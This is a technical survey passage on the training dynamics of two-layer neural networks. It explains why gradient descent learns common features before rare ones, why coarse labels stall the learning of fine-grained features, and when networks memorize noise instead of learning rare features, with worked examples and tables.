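If both alignments start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ReLU row of the table hardly changes. In the quadratic case, the common feature's alignment reaches 1 at time 9.2 and the rare one's at 92, so the gap doubles. When the common feature's alignment reaches 1, it is about 4,000 times the rare one's, up from 63 times. In the cubic case, both learning times grow about a hundredfold, to 6,700 and 67,000.

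Smaller initial weights increase the separation because the effect of the difference in frequency compounds for longer before either feature is large enough to matter. The separation shrinks when the weights start larger. For example, if both alignments in the quadratic case start at 0.5, the rare one is already at 0.54 when the common one reaches 1. The theorems therefore rely on small initial weights. Zou and colleagues draw them so small that a neuron's whole weight vector is much shorter than a single feature.

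Shen and colleagues give the general rule for activations of power $q\ge3$: the network learns a feature of frequency $\rho$ after a time of order $1/(\sigma_0^{q-2}\rho)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the size of the initial weights. (For $q=2$, a footnote in their paper gives $1/(\sigma_0\rho)$. That is too long, since solving the equation gives $\log(1/\sigma_0)/\rho$.)

Most of these theorems keep the second layer fixed, and the ReLU result depends on that choice. Suppose training also adjusts the output weight $b$ of a ReLU neuron that responds to one feature. The neuron's output is then $b\cdot a$, so the growth of $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the growth of $b$ is proportional to $a$:

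$$\frac{da}{dt}=\tfrac12\rho\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\tfrac12\rho\,a.$$

If a feature's two weights, one in each layer, both start at 0.01, they stay equal and grow exponentially. The common feature's weights reach 1 at time 9.2, when the rare feature's weights are at 0.016. This is the same growth as in the quadratic case at half the speed, and the ratio between the common and rare features is no longer fixed.

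*Alternating Gradient Flows* gives a matching formula for regression problems when both layers are trained. The waiting time before a neuron becomes active grows like the logarithm of $1/\text{(initial size)}$ when the neuron's output is of second order in its weights, as in the ReLU example, and like a power of $1/\text{(initial size)}$ when the order is higher. During this wait, a small neuron changes direction much faster than size, so it first turns toward a useful direction and then grows. The loss stays nearly flat while the neurons turn and drops when one of them reaches a size of order 1. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds the same sequence in deeper networks, where the direction of the weights settles before their overall size starts to grow rapidly.

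Adding layers can have the same effect on growth as raising the power of the activation. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, measure how long a deep network stays near its starting point when some of its layers begin at a small scale $\varepsilon$. With one small layer, the time does not depend on $\varepsilon$, as with ReLU. With two, it grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as with a quadratic activation, and with $r\ge3$ it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$, as with higher powers. Linear networks behave similarly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proves exponential growth for two layers and a faster blow-up for more, and *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) finds learning times proportional to the logarithm of the inverse initial scale.

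### Lucky neurons

The worked example starts both features at the same value, but random weights never do that exactly. How much a rare feature gains from starting higher by chance again depends on the activation. If the common feature starts at 0.01, the rare one would have to start at 0.63 to reach 1 at the same time in the quadratic case, but only at 0.092 in the cubic case.

A lucky initialization can decide which of two similarly common features is learned first, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's example of the headlights and the wheels, but it will seldom put a feature ahead of one that is ten times more common. If the starting alignments are Gaussian, the best-aligned of 100 neurons typically starts at about 2.5 times the standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Every feature has its own best-aligned neuron, so all features benefit similarly. Shen and colleagues prove that with enough neurons, the best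 initial alignment is close to $\sigma_0$ for all features at once, up to logarithmic factors.

Ren and colleagues turn this into a prediction of the whole order. For each pair of a neuron and a direction, multiply the direction's weight by the square of the initial overlap between the two. The pair with the highest product takes off first. Strike out that neuron and that direction, and the highest remaining product gives the next take-off, and so on. (The square applies to their example with a fourth-degree activation. Other activations can call for a higher power.)

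### Minibatches

Shen's and Zou's teams analyze gradient descent on the whole training set. Small batches contain a feature at the same average frequency as the whole set, so stochastic gradient descent gives the same expected growth, but the growth is less steady. If a feature has frequency 0.001 and a batch contains 100 examples of the class, about 90% of batches contain no example with the feature, and those steps leave its alignment unchanged. A batch with one such example then increases the alignment by ten times the average amount. Over many small steps, these differences average out. Hong and colleagues avoid most of the problem by using large batches, in which every subclass appears in nearly its expected share.

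Ren and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where each step uses one new example, and prove that training still follows the smooth solution if the steps are small enough. How small they must be depends on the guarantee. Predicting a direction's learning time to within a constant factor requires a step size proportional to that direction's weight. Predicting which of two directions with similar learning times is learned first requires a smaller step size, because random fluctuations early in training could otherwise reverse the order. A step size that works for the heaviest directions can be too large for the network ever to learn the lightest ones.

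In the signal-noise model, what the network has learned about a rare feature doesn't change between the feature's appearances, because all the other features are perpendicular to it. Real networks lack this protection, and Huang and colleagues argue that when common and rare tasks compete for the same parameters, updates for the common tasks can undo what the network learned from the last rare example, so the network keeps learning and forgetting the rare task. A larger model fits the common tasks well, so their gradients weaken and progress on the rare task can accumulate. The growth law leaves out this interference, so it probably understates a rare feature's disadvantage in a small model.

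### Separate time scales in other networks

Two-layer networks also learn things at widely different times in settings other than the signal-noise model, and frequency is not always the reason. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, study a wide network whose target depends on a single direction of a Gaussian input. They propose that the network learns the target's constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts in that order, with a plateau in the loss before each one. The spacing depends on $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the first layer's step size to the second's, which they take to be small so that the second layer learns much faster. The network learns the linear part at a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the part of degree $l\ge2$ at a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/(2l)}$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, it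 learns the linear, quadratic and cubic parts at times of about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, up to constants.

Berthier and colleagues prove this in special cases, and their simulations show it up to the quadratic part. Their problem has only one direction to learn, so no feature is more common than another. Their result supports the general idea that gradient descent separates time scales, but it can't be evidence for the effect of frequency.

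*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats a ReLU network as a set of pathways, each active on some of the data. It shows that a pathway shared by all the data always learns faster than one that serves only a subset, because adding examples can only speed up the shared pathway. This is the same counting argument as in the growth law, but without the noise patches.

The loss of a real network can fall smoothly even when the network learns directions abruptly and in a strict order. Ren and colleagues explain why. When there are many directions and the $p$-th has weight proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, the network learns the $p$-th direction at a time proportional to $p^{\beta}$. Learning each direction produces a sudden drop in the loss, but hundreds of these drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. In their simulation with 1,024 directions, the total loss follows a smooth power law for most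 of training.

Other recent results, from Rawal and DeWeese, conflict with the view that the leading feature takes off alone. They consider smooth activations, such as tanh, whose slope at zero is positive, which makes them nearly linear close to zero. If the network also has a single output, its features all grow together as it leaves its starting point, in proportions that the data fixes in advance. In the signal-noise model these proportions would be the frequencies multiplied by the strengths, much as in the ReLU case. The cubic case behaves differently because its slope at zero is zero, so each alignment has to build up its own growth rate.

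Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, find another case in which a network first learns features together. They train two ReLU neurons to imitate two fixed, equally weighted ones whose directions are at most 90 degrees apart. Starting from small weights, both neurons first move to the direction halfway between the two targets, then separate, one toward each. While the weights are near zero, what the targets share gives a stronger signal than the difference between them, so the network learns the shared part first even though neither target is more frequent.

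Li and colleagues also show that the two neurons separate only once their combined output is large enough to change the remaining error. Near the start, each neuron moves according to its correlation with the target, as if the other neuron were absent. If that continued, both would stay at the halfway direction.

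## Why does training stop before the fine-grained features are learned?

With coarse labels, a feature that grows 20 times more slowly than another can take far more than 20 times as long to reach the same level, so long that the network never learns it in practice. This happens because the growth law depends on the residual. An ordinary photograph of a Persian cat shows ears as well as fur, so a network that has learned ears already classifies it correctly. The photograph's residual is then close to zero, and training on it barely strengthens either feature.

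### The coarse-label theorem

Hong and colleagues prove this for a two-layer ReLU network trained with coarse labels on easy samples only. The result holds with high probability when the dimension $d$ is large and the number of subclasses $k$ is at least a certain power of $\log d$. After a number of steps polynomial in $d$ (at most some fixed power, such as $d^3$), the training loss and the error on new easy samples are both close to zero. The error on hard samples stays above a fixed constant throughout training, for any polynomial training time.

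The proof follows what Hong and colleagues call each feature's detector neurons, the small group from the previous section that responds only to that feature. They set the bias so that a random neuron responds to a given feature with probability about $d^{-2-c}$, where $c$ is a constant below 0.1. To make up for this low probability, they use about $d^{2+2c}$ neurons per class, which gives each feature roughly $d^{c}$ detectors. For $d=10{,}000$, each class would need more than 100 million neurons, and nearly all of them would respond to no feature and never change.

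All detectors of a feature receive identical updates, so we can follow training with one number per feature, the network's total response to it. This response starts out nearly the same for ears and fur.

Early in training, until some score reaches $1/d$, every residual is within about $1/d$ of one half. During this period, each step raises the alignment of the ear detectors with ears by about $\eta s/(4P)$, where $s$ is the number of patches that hold ears in a typical photograph. The fur detectors gain $1/k$ as much, because only one cat in $k$ is a Persian.

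Later, the scores are large enough to change the residuals. Let $z$ be the cat score on a cat photograph. The dog score is close to zero there, so the residual is about $e^{-z}$ once $z$ is large, and each step adds an amount proportional to $e^{-z}$ to the score:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=C\,e^{-z},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z(t)=\log\!\big(Ct+e^{z(0)}\big).$$

The score keeps growing, but only logarithmically in the training time. Hong and colleagues prove this up to small errors. After any polynomial number of steps, the score is therefore at most a constant times $\log d$, which is why the theorem covers polynomial training times. For example, $\log d^3$ is only $3\log d$.

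The shrinking residual slows the learning of ears and fur by the same factor, because the network learns both from the same photographs. At every step, the response to fur still grows only about $1/k$ as much as the response to ears. By the end of training, the response to ears is of order $\log d$, and the response to fur is at most of order $\log(d)/k$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=20$, ignoring constants, that is about 9.2 for ears and at most about 0.46 for fur.

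### A version we can solve

We can watch the levelling off in a simplified version without noise or biases. Let $u$ be the network's response to ears and $v$ its response to the fur of one breed. Both start at zero, the $k$ breeds are equally common, and the dog score on cat photographs is zero. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{r}{k},\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{u+v}}.$$

The response to fur is exactly $u/k$ at all times. For $k=20$, the solution is:

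| Time | Residual | Response to ears | Response to fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 8.8 | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | 17.6 | 0.88 |

The row for time 10 nearly matches the small network in the first section, which had alignment 2.0 with ears and 0.1 with fur. Training that network for ten times as long would only have doubled both alignments.

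If the residual had stayed at one half, fur would have reached 1 at time 40. With a shrinking residual, fur reaches 1 only when ears reach $k$, and that takes a time of roughly $e^{k+1}$. The delay is therefore exponential in the number of breeds:

| Number of breeds | Ears reach 1 at time | Fur reaches 1, if the residual stays at 1/2 | Fur reaches 1, with the shrinking residual |
|---|---|---|---|
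| 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 10 | 340 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 20 | 54,000 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 40 | 1.3 billion |

With two breeds, the network learns fur soon after ears, so the theorem needs a minimum number of subclasses. If $k$ is at least $(\log d)^2$, then $e^k$ is at least $d^{\log d}$, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $d$. "Never" therefore means that the network doesn't learn fur within polynomial time. If $k$ stays fixed while $d$ grows, the network does learn it later. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=20$, 1.3 billion is about $d^{2.3}$, so the network eventually learns fur, but too late for any ordinary training run.

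### Why more time does not help on hard samples

As the example in the second section showed, even a weak response to fur is enough when nothing competes with it. The error on hard samples therefore depends on how strong that response is relative to the distractions, and on whether this changes during training.

Suppose a close-up has one patch of fur and one patch with dog ears at a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength. Suppose also that the network has learned cat ears and dog ears equally well, with response $u$ to each. The fur adds $u/k$ to the cat score, and the faint ears add $\alpha u$ to the dog score. The dog score is higher if $\alpha > 1/k$, which for $k = 20$ breeds means dog ears at more than 5% of full strength. This condition doesn't depend on $u$, so in this model training for longer cannot change the answer, even for exponentially many steps.

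The general proof uses the same comparison with looser bounds. The faint ears can be as weak as $1/\log^4 d$ of full strength, the fur fills about $s$ patches, and the network's alignments with cat ears and dog ears may differ by a factor of up to order $\log d$. Under these bounds, $k$ must exceed $s\log^5 d$ for the faint ears to outweigh the fur, the minimum that Hong and colleagues require. The patch of strong noise then adds a random amount to each score. With at least a constant probability, the noise doesn't raise the cat score above the dog score, and the network answers "dog".

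Ordinary sizes do not reach this minimum, so the numbers in the tables illustrate the mechanism but lie far outside the range the proof covers.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that training uses only easy samples. Suppose instead that 1% of the photographs of each breed are close-ups of fur without ears. Learning ears doesn't help the network classify these close-ups, so their residual stays near one half until the network learns fur. If we add them to the simplified version with 20 breeds, fur reaches 1 at about time 3,700 instead of 1.3 billion. That is still more than a thousand times later than ears.

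Hong and colleagues concede that their setting exaggerates the bias, but they also reply that a few hard samples might not help much in practice. Real training sets are finite, and rarer features grow more slowly and carry more noise, so the network may overfit severely before it learns the fine-grained features.

That is plausible, but it relies on a mechanism that their own setting excludes. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the same work, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) specify that every training step draws fresh examples. No example repeats, so the network can't gain anything by memorizing one. With fresh examples and a constant share of close-ups, the calculation above suggests that the network would learn the fur. To show that it doesn't, we need a theorem about noise memorization on a fixed training set, such as the one Zou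 and colleagues prove.

The manually tuned biases make the proof possible, but the imbalance between ears and fur comes from the difference in frequency and the shared residual. Gradient descent does not train the biases. After each step, Hong and colleagues lower each neuron's bias by the length of that neuron's weight change divided by $\log^5 d$. This is too little to affect a strong response to a feature, but enough to keep weak responses to noise at zero. Without a threshold, the noise from many patches would add up and overwhelm the features. Hong and colleagues point out that even a linear model with ideal weights would fail on this data for that reason. They tie each bias to the neuron's own weight change because a fixed schedule would have put the slow fur detectors at a disadvantage.

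Freezing the second layer makes the result weaker than when both layers are trained. In the previous section's example with both layers trained, each feature's two weights start at 0.01 and grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The network's response to the feature is their product, so it starts at 0.0001. By the time the response to ears has grown 92,000-fold to 9.2, the response to fur has grown by only the twentieth root of 92,000, or about 1.8-fold, to 0.00018. With the second layer frozen, it would be 0.46. For fur to reach 1, the response to ears would have to reach about $10^{76}$.

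The result also doesn't depend on cross-entropy. With a squared loss that pushes the cat score toward 1, the residual in the simplified version is $1-u-v$, which goes to zero as the score approaches 1. The response to fur then stops growing at $1/21$, or about 0.05, whereas with cross-entropy it keeps increasing slowly.

Under either loss, the network stops learning a feature when the residuals of the examples that contain it vanish. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) contains a general lemma about this. The gradient from an example is its residual multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output to the weights, so if the residuals of a group of examples go to zero while the sensitivity stays bounded, the group's gradient also goes to zero. In the paper's squared-loss experiments, a group of unusual but mutually similar inputs kept large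 residuals throughout training, and so kept its influence on the network. With cross-entropy, the lemma predicts that a group loses its influence once the network classifies it confidently.

### When the common feature leaves errors behind

A network can go on to learn narrower features if the common feature leaves part of the labels unexplained. This happens in the networks of *Make Haste Slowly*, where pathways used for only some of the data learn what the faster shared pathway could not.

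The mechanism also appears under more ordinary training than in the theorem of Hong and colleagues. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, train both layers of a ReLU network without biases together, using stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. Their inputs are strings of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR. The third entry is a shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The XOR rule holds for every example, so it is not a rare feature. It is harder to learn because neither of the first two entries alone carries any information about the label.

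LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network's alignment with the shortcut grows exponentially at first. Its growth then slows because the network already classifies most examples by a large margin, and the same slowdown holds back learning of the XOR rule. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on the others. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent. In a simulation with $d=100$ and $\lambda=0.1$, alignment with the XOR rule also stayed far below alignment with the shortcut.

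Their proof of the slowdown requires $\lambda$ to shrink, much as the theorem of Hong and colleagues requires that training include no hard samples. Examples that contradict the shortcut keep a large residual, as the close-ups of fur do. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a constant $\lambda$, but it suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR rule and keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of neurons for each.

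## When does the network memorize noise instead of learning a rare feature?

A network that has learned only the common feature still misclassifies or barely fits the training examples that lack it. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights until it fits those examples too, either by learning their rare feature or by memorizing the noise in each one. Which one happens depends mainly on how many examples share the feature and how long the noise vectors are. For a feature of length 1, noise usually grows faster when its squared length exceeds the number of training examples that contain the feature.

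### How fast a noise vector grows

We can derive this comparison from the same update rule that gave the growth law for features. Let $\xi_i$ be the noise patch of training example $i$, and take the inner product of the update with $\xi_i$. The feature patches and the noise patches of other examples are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to $\xi_i$, so only the example's own noise patch is left:

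$$\Delta\langle w,\xi_i\rangle=\tilde\eta\;\frac{1}{n}\;\|\xi_i\|^2\;r_i\;\sigma'\big(\langle w,\xi_i\rangle\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples in the neuron's class. This is the growth law for a feature with frequency $1/n$ and strength $\|\xi_i\|$. A noise vector is as rare as anything in the training set can be, but it can also be very strong.

A feature of length 1 that appears with frequency $\rho$ has growth factor $\rho$, while the noise $\xi_i$ has growth factor $\|\xi_i\|^2/n$. The noise therefore has the larger growth factor when $\|\xi_i\|^2$ exceeds $\rho n$, the number of examples that contain the feature.

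Suppose the class "cat" has 1,000 training examples, and 20 of them are close-ups that show Persian fur but no ears. The factor for fur is 0.020. If each noise vector has length 5, its factor is $25/1000=0.025$, so noise grows slightly faster than fur. If each noise vector has length 1, its factor is 0.001, so fur grows 20 times faster than noise.

Noise has another advantage, because a random weight vector has a larger inner product with a longer vector. In the example, the inner product with a noise vector of length 5 starts about five times higher than the alignment with fur. This hardly matters with ReLU but matters a great deal with activations of higher power. Shen and colleagues analyze powers $q\ge3$. If the noise vectors have length $\sigma_\xi$, the network memorizes an example after a time of order $n/(\sigma_0^{q-2}\sigma_\xi^q)$ and learns a feature of frequency $\rho$ after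 a time of order $1/(\sigma_0^{q-2}\rho)$. It therefore fails to learn any feature whose frequency is far below $\sigma_\xi^q/n$. With a cubic activation, this cutoff is 0.125 in our example, so about an eighth of the cats would have to be close-ups of fur for the network to learn it.

The comparison matters only for examples the network has not yet fitted. The 980 photographs with ears also contain noise, but their residuals shrink as the network learns ears, and the network then stops memorizing their noise.

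More data with the same proportion of close-ups helps the network learn the feature rather than memorize noise. With 10,000 cats and 200 close-ups, the factor for fur is still 0.020, but the factor for noise of length 5 falls to 0.0025. Adding only photographs with ears doesn't help, because the network still has only the original 20 close-ups, each with the same noise as before.

Shen and colleagues tested something similar on artificial inputs of 15 pixels, where one pixel held the feature and the rest held noise. They started with a training set in which the feature appeared equally often at every pixel, then added examples where it was always at the same pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, a small convolutional network trained on the larger set did no better on balanced test data than one trained on the balanced part alone, and sometimes did worse. The growth law explains why the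 extra examples didn't help, but it doesn't explain why they sometimes made the results worse.

### The first theorem

Shen and colleagues prove the result for data with one common feature and several minor ones below the cutoff. When the network first classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin, it has not learned any of the minor features. Its weights are roughly the sum of the common feature and the noise vectors of the examples that lack it. On new examples with a minor feature, the network does little better than guess, so its error is nearly half the total frequency of the minor features. With the parameters they use as an illustration, half of all examples contain a minor feature, so the error is near one quarter.

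The theorem covers training only up to that step, and Shen and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out learning the minor features later. They expect the gradients to stay small once the network fits every example. Small gradients also limit how much the network learns about fur under coarse labels. Later theorems cover longer training.

### Common feature, then noise

Zou and colleagues follow the network through three phases. Their activation is quadratic, so growth is exponential. Their model sets the frequency of the rare feature to about $n^{-3/4}$ and the squared length of a noise vector to about $n^{1/2}$, where $n$ is the size of the whole training set. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the growth rates for 10,000 examples are:

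| What the network can learn | Growth rate | Value at $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 1 | 1 |
| Noise vector of one example | $n^{1/2}/n$ | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | $n^{-3/4}$ | 0.001 |

In the first phase, the network learns the common features while everything else stays close to its starting value. In the second phase, the network already fits the examples with a common feature well, but those with a rare feature still have residuals near one half. The network learns the noise in these examples ten times faster than their rare feature, until it fits each one using its noise. In the final phase, all the residuals shrink toward zero and the network keeps what it has learned.

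The tenfold difference in rates produces a very large gap in growth because the conditions set by Zou's team require very small initial weights, below about $10^{-12}$ at this size. If the alignments with both features start at $10^{-12}$, the common feature's alignment reaches 1 at time 28. The noise vectors are ten times longer than a feature, so their inner products with the weights start near $10^{-11}$ and reach 1 at about time 2,500. By then, the rare feature's alignment has grown only about 13-fold, to roughly $10^{-11}$.

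Zou and colleagues conclude that the test error is at least $\rho/2.01$, or about 0.05% here. The network misclassifies nearly half of the new examples with a rare feature, because faint common features of the other class mislead it. The theorem covers only about $1/\eta$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, which is fewer than the second phase takes. A separate lemma shows that the alignment with the rare features stays close to its starting size for any polynomial number of steps after that phase.

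### Two kinds of noise

Oh and Yun compare five growth speeds instead of three, because their model has three levels of rarity and two kinds of noise, strong "dominant" noise and weaker background noise. While the residuals are still large, the speed of a feature is the number of examples that contain it, and the speed of a noise vector is its squared length. They assume this order, from fastest to slowest:

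1. common features
2. dominant noise
3. rare features
4. background noise
5. extremely rare features

Under ordinary training, the network learns the common features and fits the remaining examples through their dominant noise, after which the gradient is almost zero. Oh and Yun prove that the network fits the whole training set but does about as well as random guessing on new examples with a rare or extremely rare feature. This holds from the time the network fits the data until a polynomial number of steps later, a much longer period than the theorem of Shen's team covers. The rank of background noise matters for Cutout, a data augmentation method that removes random patches, including some of the dominant noise.

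Oh and Yun also ran a simulation with 300 examples and patches of 2,000 numbers. The feature frequencies were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Each input had one feature patch, one patch of dominant noise with standard deviation 0.25, and one of background noise with standard deviation 0.15. The network had one neuron per class, with an activation whose slope is 0.1 for negative inputs and rises gradually to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1.

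With these settings, each class has about 150 examples, and the common feature appears in about 120 of them. The squared length of a dominant noise vector is about $0.25^2\times2000=125$. The last column of the table shows how far each quantity has grown, with Oh and Yun's activation, when the inner product with a dominant noise vector reaches 1. The calculation assumes that every inner product starts at zero, that all residuals stay at one half, and that noise vectors don't overlap.

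| What the network can learn | Setting | Speed | Inner product when dominant noise reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant noise | Standard deviation 0.25 | 125 | 1 |
| Common feature | Frequency 0.8 | 120 | 0.90 |
| Background noise | Standard deviation 0.15 | 45 | 0.14 |
| Rare feature | Frequency 0.15 | 22.5 | 0.06 |
| Extremely rare feature | Frequency 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.02 |

The learning speeds don't follow the assumed ranking. Dominant noise is learned about as fast as the common feature, and background noise is learned twice as fast as the rare feature. Oh and Yun acknowledge that the settings don't exactly match their assumptions, but the network still learned only the common feature under ordinary training, as they predict.

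The table suggests that the network fails to learn the rare feature because dominant noise in the same examples grows more than five times as fast. Any background noise that also outgrows the rare feature only helps the network fit those examples sooner, which doesn't change the result under ordinary training. The network can still learn the common feature, even though it reaches 0.90 while the dominant noise reaches 1, because the feature only has to grow large before the network fits the examples that contain it. The proof requires the common feature to have a clear lead because that makes the phases easy to separate.

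Even when the parameters satisfy the assumptions, the network can learn the common feature and the dominant noise at nearly the same speed for ordinary values of $d$. In Oh and Yun's example, the two speeds are of order $d^{0.4}$ and $d^{0.39}$. Their ratio, $d^{0.01}$, is only 1.08 for $d=2{,}000$ and doesn't reach 2 until $d$ is about $10^{30}$.

The simulation also departs from the theory by using 300 examples, while the theory assumes far fewer than $\sqrt d$, which is about 45 here. With 300 examples, the small overlaps between noise vectors add up. If the network has memorized all 300 dominant noise vectors equally, a new noise vector typically produces an inner product about 0.4 times as large as a memorized one, far more than the rare feature's 0.06. That would make the network's answers on rare examples close to guesses, as in the theorem, but for a different reason. Oh and Yun's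 plots show how strongly the network responds to each feature, not how often it classifies new examples correctly.

A second simulation used ten neurons per class and slightly different frequencies and noise, once with the same activation and once with a smoothed ReLU. In the ReLU version, the rare feature and the background noise had almost equal speeds, 30 and 29. Both versions showed the same trends, so the result doesn't depend on having a single neuron or on the exact ranking.

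### When even a universal feature loses

A feature can lose to noise even if every example contains it. Cao and colleagues prove this for their two-patch model, where the feature has length $\|\mu\|$ and the noise vectors have length about $\sigma_p\sqrt d$. By the argument above, the network learns the feature at a rate proportional to $\|\mu\|^q$ and memorizes an example at a rate proportional to $(\sigma_p\sqrt d)^q/n$. The ratio of the two is

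$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q,$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If this product is large, the network learns the feature and its test loss approaches zero. If it is small, the network fits the training set just as well, but its alignment with the feature stays near the starting value and its test loss stays above a constant. Only a narrow band between the two cases, about as wide as some logarithmic factors, is left open.

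In the proof, Cao's team first tracks the feature and noise coefficients while the residuals are roughly constant, until one coefficient reaches order 1. By then it is far larger than the other, and the team shows that this difference persists while the training loss falls.

For $q=3$ and 100 examples, the network learns the feature if the signal-to-noise ratio is above about 0.22, ignoring constants, so it can learn a feature less than a quarter as long as the noise. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples contain the feature, $\rho n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ replaces $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ in the comparison. For a feature of length 1, this again gives the cutoff of Shen and colleagues.

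The threshold for ReLU is different. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, also allow a small share $p$ of the labels to be wrong and let the noise overlap slightly with the feature. They prove that the test error is close to $p$, the best possible, if $n\|\mu\|^4$ is larger than a constant times $\sigma_p^4 d$, and at least $p+0.1$ if $n\|\mu\|^4$ is smaller than another constant times $\sigma_p^4 d$.

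A ReLU neuron doesn't learn faster as its inner product with the feature or the noise grows, so neither gets an increasing lead over the other. Kou and colleagues show that the ratio of the feature a neuron has learned to the total noise it has memorized stays of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ throughout training. The network always learns some of the feature and memorizes some noise, and the test error depends on which has the larger effect on a new example.

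A rough calculation reproduces their threshold. When the network has fitted all $n$ examples, each noise coefficient is of order 1 and the feature's coefficient is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. A new noise vector overlaps with each memorized one by about $1/\sqrt d$, with random signs, so the overlaps add up to about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The feature outweighs the noise if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2>\sqrt{n/d}$, or equivalently $n\|\mu\|^4>\sigma_p^4d$. For 100 examples and a million dimensions, this requires a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the cubic activation.

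Kou's team trained a network with ten neurons per class on 20 examples, a tenth of them mislabeled. The feature had length 5 and the noise had standard deviation 1 in 100 dimensions, so $n\|\mu\|^4$ was 125 times $\sigma_p^4 d$. The training loss fell toward zero and the test error reached the optimum of 0.1, even though the network also fitted the wrong labels.

By the same rough calculation, the network learns a feature of length 1 and frequency $\rho$ only if $\rho$ is above about $\|\xi\|^2/\sqrt{nd}$. Shen and colleagues derive the same cutoff for a linear classifier that averages the training patches, each multiplied by its label. In the example with 1,000 cats, noise of length 5, and patches of 100 million numbers, this cutoff is 0.00008, far below fur's frequency of 0.02, whereas the cubic network's cutoff was 0.125. Shen and colleagues conclude that nonlinear networks memorize noise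 in many cases where linear models would learn the feature, though they note that the averaging classifier is tailored to their data.

Oh and Yun prove that a network with an activation close to a leaky ReLU still guesses on rare examples, because the inputs also contain faint copies of common features. Their network responds weakly to the rare feature, but they assume that the faint copies, at a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength, are strong enough to outweigh that response. Specifically, the speed of the rare feature must be far below $\alpha^2$ times that of the dominant noise. With a nearly linear activation, then, the failure on rare examples requires misleading content in the test inputs, as in the theorem for coarse labels. With a quadratic or cubic activation, the response to the rare feature is close to zero.

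### Noise in the labels

Deliberately flipping some training labels can reduce test error when the network would otherwise memorize noise. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, using the two-patch model with a squared ReLU and a feature so weak that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small. Standard gradient descent memorizes the noise, and its test error is at least 0.24. When each training label is instead flipped with a small probability, with new random flips at every step, the training loss never becomes small, but the test error falls toward zero as $d$ grows beyond $n^2$.

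A flipped label reverses the sign of an example's residual, so the gradient step removes some of that example's noise from the weights. This correction is largest for the examples the network has memorized best. If 10% of labels flip, steps that add an example's noise and steps that remove it balance on average when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9. Huang, Han and colleagues prove that memorization stays below a constant while alignment with the feature keeps growing. This is probably because the flips largely average out for a feature that all the examples share, whereas each noise vector depends on one example's flips.

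They also trained VGG-16, a deep image classifier, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images. Flipping labels improved test accuracy at every noise level, and the improvement grew with the noise. But the method is slow. They estimate that it needs about $1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ times as many steps as standard training takes to fit the training set.

The theorem covers a feature that is weak but present in every example, so it doesn't show that flipping labels would help the network learn a rare one. With 20 close-ups of fur and a 10% flip rate, only about two of their labels flip at each step, and the number varies a lot from step to step. The averaging that protects a feature present in every example would be much weaker here.

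Permanently wrong labels can lead the network to memorize noise. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyzes a ReLU network on data where a fixed share of each class is mislabeled and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of order 1. In the first stage, the network learns the feature, fits the correctly labeled examples, and assigns the mislabeled ones to their true class. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero because the network memorizes the noise of many mislabeled examples. The test error is then at least half the lower of the two classes' mislabeling rates.

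That harm depends on reusing training noise at test time. Each test input in the paper contains a noise vector from the training set, with fresh noise added, to imitate backgrounds that recur in real images. If the test noise were entirely fresh, the threshold of Kou and colleagues would predict an almost optimal test error in this regime, at least for low rates of mislabeling, because $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4d)$ is about $d/n$, which is large.

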